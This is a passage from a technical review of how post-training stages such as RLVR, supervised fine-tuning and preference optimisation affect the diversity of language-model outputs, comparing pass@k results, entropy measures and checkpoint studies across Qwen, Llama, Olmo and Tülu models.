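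Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They compared Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

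The researchers conclude that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions its base model could already reach, but does not give it new solutions. In their training runs, though, the loss of solutions was small at first. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B over the course of one run, on 821 competition problems from the same source as its training set and on MATH500.

| Training steps | Competition, pass@1 | Competition, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
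|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, with almost no drop in pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy on the competition problems rose by three points and pass@256 fell by more than four. Three of the other five training methods tested ended with a slightly higher pass@256 on these problems than the base model. The finding that base models overtake trained ones everywhere is therefore overstated for these runs, but the steady decline in pass@256 with longer training is more convincing.

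Lower variety explains only part of the decline. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs had the same entropy as the base model's. The trained model then solved slightly more problems at large k than before, but still fewer than the base model. So training had also changed which answers were likely, in a way that more random sampling could not undo. Adding a small KL penalty did not help either, as it left accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

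Distillation had the opposite effect. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions beat its base model at every k tested, so post-training can add solutions when they come from a stronger model.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right answer to a math problem by luck or through faulty steps. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. They also point out that guessing can hardly explain the programming results, because a solution must pass every test.

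Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that lucky answers, which are right despite faulty reasoning, matter more than this. They first explain why RLVR should improve reasoning even though it rewards only the final answer. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, and sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time while faulty reasoning does so 30% of the time. Three quarters of the rewarded attempts are then sound, so training makes sound reasoning more likely. They acknowledge that this argument fails on problems where a faulty habit happens to give the right answer.

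They then compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, counting an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the final answer were right. A smaller language model judged each solution several times. The base model caught up over many attempts when only final answers counted, as Yue and colleagues had found. The trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 attempts, when the reasoning also had to be right. The 2025 result is more persuasive because those problems appeared after the cutoff for the base model's training data.

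This weakens the claim that RLVR adds nothing, but it does not overturn the evidence that solutions can be lost. The trained model's advantage was much smaller on two easier benchmarks. On Minerva, where Yue and colleagues saw the nine-point deficit, the trained model showed no improvement even by the stricter standard. The test also covers only one pair of models, and its results depend on the judge. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model that knows how to solve a problem could still fail by skipping steps.

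### A replication with ten attempts

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) re-tested many reasoning models under the same conditions and reported no consistent loss of diversity. The table shows how many percentage points each of four models was ahead of the model it started from. The first three were trained with reinforcement learning, and S1.1-7B was trained with supervised fine-tuning on solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

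| Model | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@10 | AMC 2023, pass@1 | AMC 2023, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | +9.0 | +0.2 | +6.1 | −1.7 |
| II-Thought | +2.5 | −3.6 | +6.3 | +0.2 |
| Open-RS3 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| S1.1-7B | +5.7 | +13.5 | +5.8 | +9.7 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues write that pass@k fell only where pass@1 fell too. Their figures include three exceptions: DeepScaleR on AMC, II-Thought on AIME 2024, and Open-RS3 on AIME 2024, which was 0.6 points behind at five attempts. DeepScaleR's lead shrank with more attempts on all three benchmarks, as one would expect if training mostly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. S1.1-7B was well ahead at both one and ten attempts on all three, in line with what Yue and colleagues found for distillation. Its lead grew with more attempts on AIME 2024 and AMC but shrank slightly on AIME 2025, from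 11.9 points to 10.4.

The study did not reproduce the loss of diversity, but it had little chance of doing so. It stopped at ten attempts, well short of the point where base models usually catch up. The three models with reinforcement learning started from a distilled model rather than a base model. These benchmarks also have only 30 or 40 problems, so a single problem changes the score by about three percentage points.

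### Solutions gained and lost

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggests that both sides were partly right. It followed the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but pass@256 did not rise, because as training went on the model stopped solving a larger number of problems that it had previously been able to solve. When the researchers limited training to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

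The problems most at risk are those a model solves only occasionally. If it is right 1% of the time and makes eight attempts per training step, all eight fail 92% of the time, and the problem then has no effect on training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes ordering the training problems to get past this limit. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes how a small sample of attempts at such problems can lead training to settle on a wrong answer. It suggests preserving entropy on those problems and letting the model narrow on easy ones. Yue and colleagues saw a hint that sample size matters when raising the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@k at large k.

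*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) likewise concludes that a base model overtakes a trained one because of how training redistributes probability among problems, and that the crossing does not mark a fixed ceiling. Scale may also matter. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied RLVR to a base model with a trillion parameters, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. In that later phase the model became more consistent on problems it could already solve, apparently without losing the ability to solve others.

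All of this concerns RLVR. The evidence on preference optimisation is thinner and mixed. In the experiment with Soft Preference Learning, ordinary DPO fell behind on hard problems when the models had many attempts. DPO lowered the share of TruthfulQA questions that Olmo 3 Think answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts from 21.5% to 13.8%. On the geometry problems, DPO lowered the same measure from 61% to 55% in the Instruct line but raised it from 60% to 62% in the Think line.

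## Which stage of training makes answers more uniform

The sceptical reading of small error margins is that preference optimisation causes them, but almost every preference-tuned model has also been through SFT, and many have been through RLVR. A few developers publish a copy of their model after each stage, so researchers can measure how much variety each stage removes. In most of these models the largest drop comes at SFT, before any preference training. Preference optimisation often reduces variety further, and on some measures it causes the largest drop.

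### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues measured the average distance in meaning between Olmo 3's responses after each training stage. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | 93% |

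Think lost 62 percentage points at SFT and only 4 at DPO, while Instruct lost 38 at SFT and 23 at DPO. SFT therefore looks like the main cause in both lines, with DPO a substantial second cause in Instruct.

The Instruct figures are misleading, however, because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT model, whose variety had already fallen to 38% of the base model's. This second round of SFT raised variety to 62% of the base model's. DPO then removed nearly all of that gain, and this was the only large drop in the training specific to Instruct.

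Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO barely reduced Think's variety because SFT had left little to remove. This can only be part of the reason. DPO removed 37% of the variety Instruct still had after SFT, and if it had removed the same proportion from Think, Think would have lost 14 points instead of 4. The two models' preference data also differed, since Instruct's included longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

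The source of the SFT examples may matter as much as the method. Think was trained on solutions from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources, including three GPT models. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) found that fine-tuning on machine-written text from diverse sources can preserve more of a model's variety. But Instruct's data also left out written-out reasoning and added tasks such as function calling, and no two versions of Olmo 3 differ only in the number of models that supplied their training examples.

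The RL-Zero result suggests that reinforcement learning need not narrow a model much. But the RL-Zero models also learned less, scoring 50% to 61% on GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think. RLVR also had a large effect on arithmetic that is not apparent from the average. In the Instruct line, it removed 37 points of the base model's variety on GSM8K, out of a total loss of about 55.

### One-word answers at each stage

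Parikh gave open checkpoints the 96 one-word prompts from the census and collected 20 answers per prompt. This comes closer to measuring answer variance than comparing whole responses does. The table shows the entropy of each model's answers in bits.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

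SFT accounts for 88% of the total fall in entropy in the larger Olmo model and 73% in the smaller one. In Tülu 3, the stages after SFT together slightly increased entropy. SFT also moved all three models furthest towards the answers of other companies' models.

Part of the drop at SFT comes from the model learning to answer at all. A base model may continue "Name a tree" with more instructions or an unrelated sentence, and each stray word is counted as another answer. Parikh therefore compared the probabilities the models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base models already gave the most popular answer the highest probability in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance, and SFT did not raise that share. In the 32B model, SFT increased the top answer's share of the probability among these candidates from 44% to 58%. So SFT made the model favour the popular answer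 more strongly, but by less than the sampled answers suggest.

The pattern was different for the word "serendipity". When asked 200 times to pick a word, the 32B base model never said it. After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%, but DPO reduced it to 7% and RL to 2%. The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples. In some of them, a made-up tool for generating random words returns it more often than any other word. Parikh cannot show that these examples caused the model to pick it so often.

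### Uncertainty over the next word

The ranking of training stages is less consistent when measured by branching factor. Yang and colleagues found that SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5% in Olmo 2 7B. In the 13B version, DPO had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. SFT again had the larger effect in RLHFlow, an open training recipe from a different group.

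The reversal between two sizes of the same model is a reason not to name one stage as the cause in every model. Two sizes are also too few to show that preference optimisation matters more as models grow, and in the census, the larger Olmo model lost a greater share of its entropy at SFT than the smaller one did.

### Whether SFT creates the uniformity or reveals it

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that SFT might only bring out a preference for popular answers that base models already have. They first took Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models from after each training stage and sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests. For most requests, the average similarity between responses was already above 0.7 after SFT, and DPO and RLVR raised it only modestly.

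This comparison leaves out the base models, so it cannot show how much SFT changed the responses. Schaeffer and colleagues also found a similarity of about 0.7 between responses with different ideas, so a score of 0.7 may not mean that responses share the same ideas.

Their training experiments are more informative. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five test topics. The metaphors taught only the form, "[topic] is a [something]". For four of the five topics, the model still gave one comparison clearly more often than any other, a preference it must have learned before fine-tuning.

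The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When it used the sixth most common comparison, that comparison appeared in only 1% to 12% of answers. A single implausible example had no effect. After training on a metaphor that called time a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

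Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify uniformity but cannot introduce it. Their own results qualify this, because the model did learn the implausible comparison for time when the data contained five to seven copies of the example. Real SFT sets contain millions of examples, so a teacher's most common answer could easily appear that often.

They also found that certain prompts make a base model's answers nearly as uniform as a chat model's, without further training. This is evidence that the favourite answers did not originate in preference optimisation, but it does not show which stage of training makes a model give them so reliably in ordinary use.

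### Studies that blame preference optimisation

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about which stage makes answers more uniform. Liu sampled ten responses to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and grouped those with similar spelling. The main evidence comes from Zephyr, a chat model made by training Mistral-7B with SFT and then DPO. Liu repeated the test on Tülu 3 8B, whose final version was also trained with RLVR.

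| Model and measure | Base | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, questions where all ten responses form one group | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Zephyr, average number of groups | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Zephyr, entropy per token (natural logarithms) | 1.175 | 1.055 | 0.776 |
| Tülu 3, questions where all ten responses form one group | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Tülu 3, average number of groups | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

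In Zephyr, the average number of answer groups per question fell by almost the same amount at each stage. In Tülu 3, it fell at SFT and then recovered most of the loss. Liu attributes the narrowing to DPO because the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group rose most at that stage, but in Zephyr that rise was from three questions to eight.

The per-token entropy supports Liu better. In Zephyr, it fell more than twice as much during DPO as during SFT. The equivalent branching factor was roughly 3.2 in the base model, 2.9 after SFT and 2.2 after DPO. Preference optimisation therefore narrowed this model's predictions more than SFT did.

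Liu's most striking result comes from Qwen3-14B, where the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group rose from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% in the finished one. Qwen's developers have not published the SFT checkpoint, so this result cannot settle the dispute over which stage is responsible. The share also depends on response length. In a smaller test with the finished model, it fell from 32% to 8% when Liu raised the limit from 40 tokens to 200.

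Studies of stories provide stronger evidence that preference optimisation makes answers more uniform. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) used 53 writing prompts from Reddit to compare stories by two 7B Olmo models, from the first and second generations, with 2,650 stories by people. Variety among the models' stories for the same prompt fell at both SFT and DPO. DPO had a much stronger effect than SFT on recall, the share of human stories that resemble at least one of the model's, and RLVR changed little. Karouzos and colleagues cite *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* as another study that traces the loss of variety in creative tasks to the reward stage.

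### How the studies can disagree

The branching-factor study and the story study both tested Olmo 2 7B, but their results differ on which stage reduced variety more. The branching factor fell about twice as much at SFT as at DPO, while recall fell much more at DPO. Both results can be correct, because the branching factor measures how uncertain a model is about its next word, while recall measures how much of the range of human writing the model's stories cover. If DPO moves all the stories towards one polished style, recall can fall sharply even if the model still has many ways to phrase each sentence.

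Which stage appears to reduce diversity most also depends on how researchers measure the loss. In the poem test on Tülu 3 70B described earlier, SFT removed two and a half times as many points of diversity as DPO, but each stage removed about half of what was there before it. A measure with a threshold, such as Liu's test of whether all responses fall into a single group, can miss an early loss entirely. It doesn't register a drop from nine groups to five among ten responses, but it does register a later drop from two groups to one.

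The effect of training can also depend on the task. DPO halved the variety of Tülu 3's poems, but the later stages hardly affected the 8B version's one-word answers. Raters have strong opinions about what makes a good poem but little reason to prefer one tree to another as a one-word answer, so preference training probably pushes poems more strongly toward uniformity.

The step from base model to SFT is the hardest to measure fairly, because the two need different prompts. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that the same finished models wrote less varied stories in the chat format than when they continued a text. A study that switches to the chat format at SFT therefore counts the format's effect as part of SFT's effect. To keep the base models on task, Peeperkorn and colleagues also started each story with the opening words of a different human story, which added variety at every stage.

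Answer variance on a benchmark depends on final answers to questions with a right answer, which few of these studies measure. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) comes closest. It found that as SFT on reasoning tasks raised single-attempt accuracy, pass@k fell quickly, and reinforcement learning did not restore it. The paper attributes the fall to models settling on one line of reasoning and one final answer. But SFT does not always lower pass@k. Distillation, a form of SFT, raised it in Yue and colleagues' tests.

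### What each method does with its data

SFT and preference optimisation can both make a model's answers less varied. SFT trains a model to predict its examples, so if 60% of the examples give one answer and 40% another, the ideal model gives them in those proportions. But if 60% of raters prefer one answer, preference optimisation at typical settings trains the model to give that answer almost every time. SFT has that effect only if nearly all its examples give the same answer.

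In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested the effect of one-sided training data. They took questions about everyday decisions in which two cultural values conflict, such as individualism and collectivism, and trained models to favour one of them. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

All three methods made the favoured value dominate, even on topics not covered in training. With SFT, models chose it on nearly all new questions after training on a small fraction of the data. Their open-ended answers shifted the same way, although the training used only multiple-choice questions.

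The models also became worse at arguing for the other value when asked to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer expressed it. In Llama 3.1, a few more training updates on recognition questions raised both recognition and the ability to follow such requests from near zero to over 90%, while the model's default answers mostly stayed the same. The model had therefore not permanently lost the other viewpoint, although it had become hard to elicit.

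The experiment is good evidence that narrowing can happen without preference data. Its results can't be used to rank the training methods, because Dierking and colleagues did not apply them one after another, and real SFT data is rarely as one-sided as theirs. The experiment also measures whether a model takes the same side across many questions, not whether it repeats its answer when asked the same question again.

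A model can also pick up a narrow range of answers during SFT by imitating a model that has had preference training, even if it has had none itself. The GPT models that supplied examples for Olmo 3 Instruct had been through preference training. A loss of variety measured at SFT may therefore have begun with preference training in an earlier model.

### What "preference-tuned" can mean

For most of the open models above, "preference-tuned" means that the model has had full post-training, so its differences from its base model can't be attributed to preference optimisation alone. They also include the effect of SFT, which was usually larger. But preference optimisation does have its own effect, which Kirk and colleagues isolated on summaries, and it had a larger effect than SFT on Zephyr's token predictions and the Olmo stories. For arithmetic and other tasks with checkable answers, RLVR may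 matter more than either.

The premise of the sceptical argument should therefore be that post-training, of which preference optimisation is one part, reduces output diversity. This makes the argument harder to test, because the amount of preference training is a poor guide to how much narrowing to expect. A developer could skip DPO and still release a model with very uniform answers.

Outsiders cannot measure how each stage affects variety in closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, because the developers do not publish their base models or the checkpoints between stages. Outsiders also do not know how much preference training each model had, how strong the penalty was for moving away from the reference model, or which models wrote the SFT examples. Developers may also alternate between stages instead of running each once, in which case there may be no single SFT step to compare with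 a single preference step.

A published checkpoint can behave differently from the model that customers use. Parikh ran a compressed copy of the final version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open model from Nvidia, on a local machine. Its answers averaged 3.57 bits of surprisal, compared with 1.90 through a commercial provider, and the two versions had the same most common answer in only 58 of 96 categories. The difference in surprisal is larger than the effect of DPO in any of the three pipelines, so a comparison between stages is reliable only if every checkpoint runs on the same system with the same settings.
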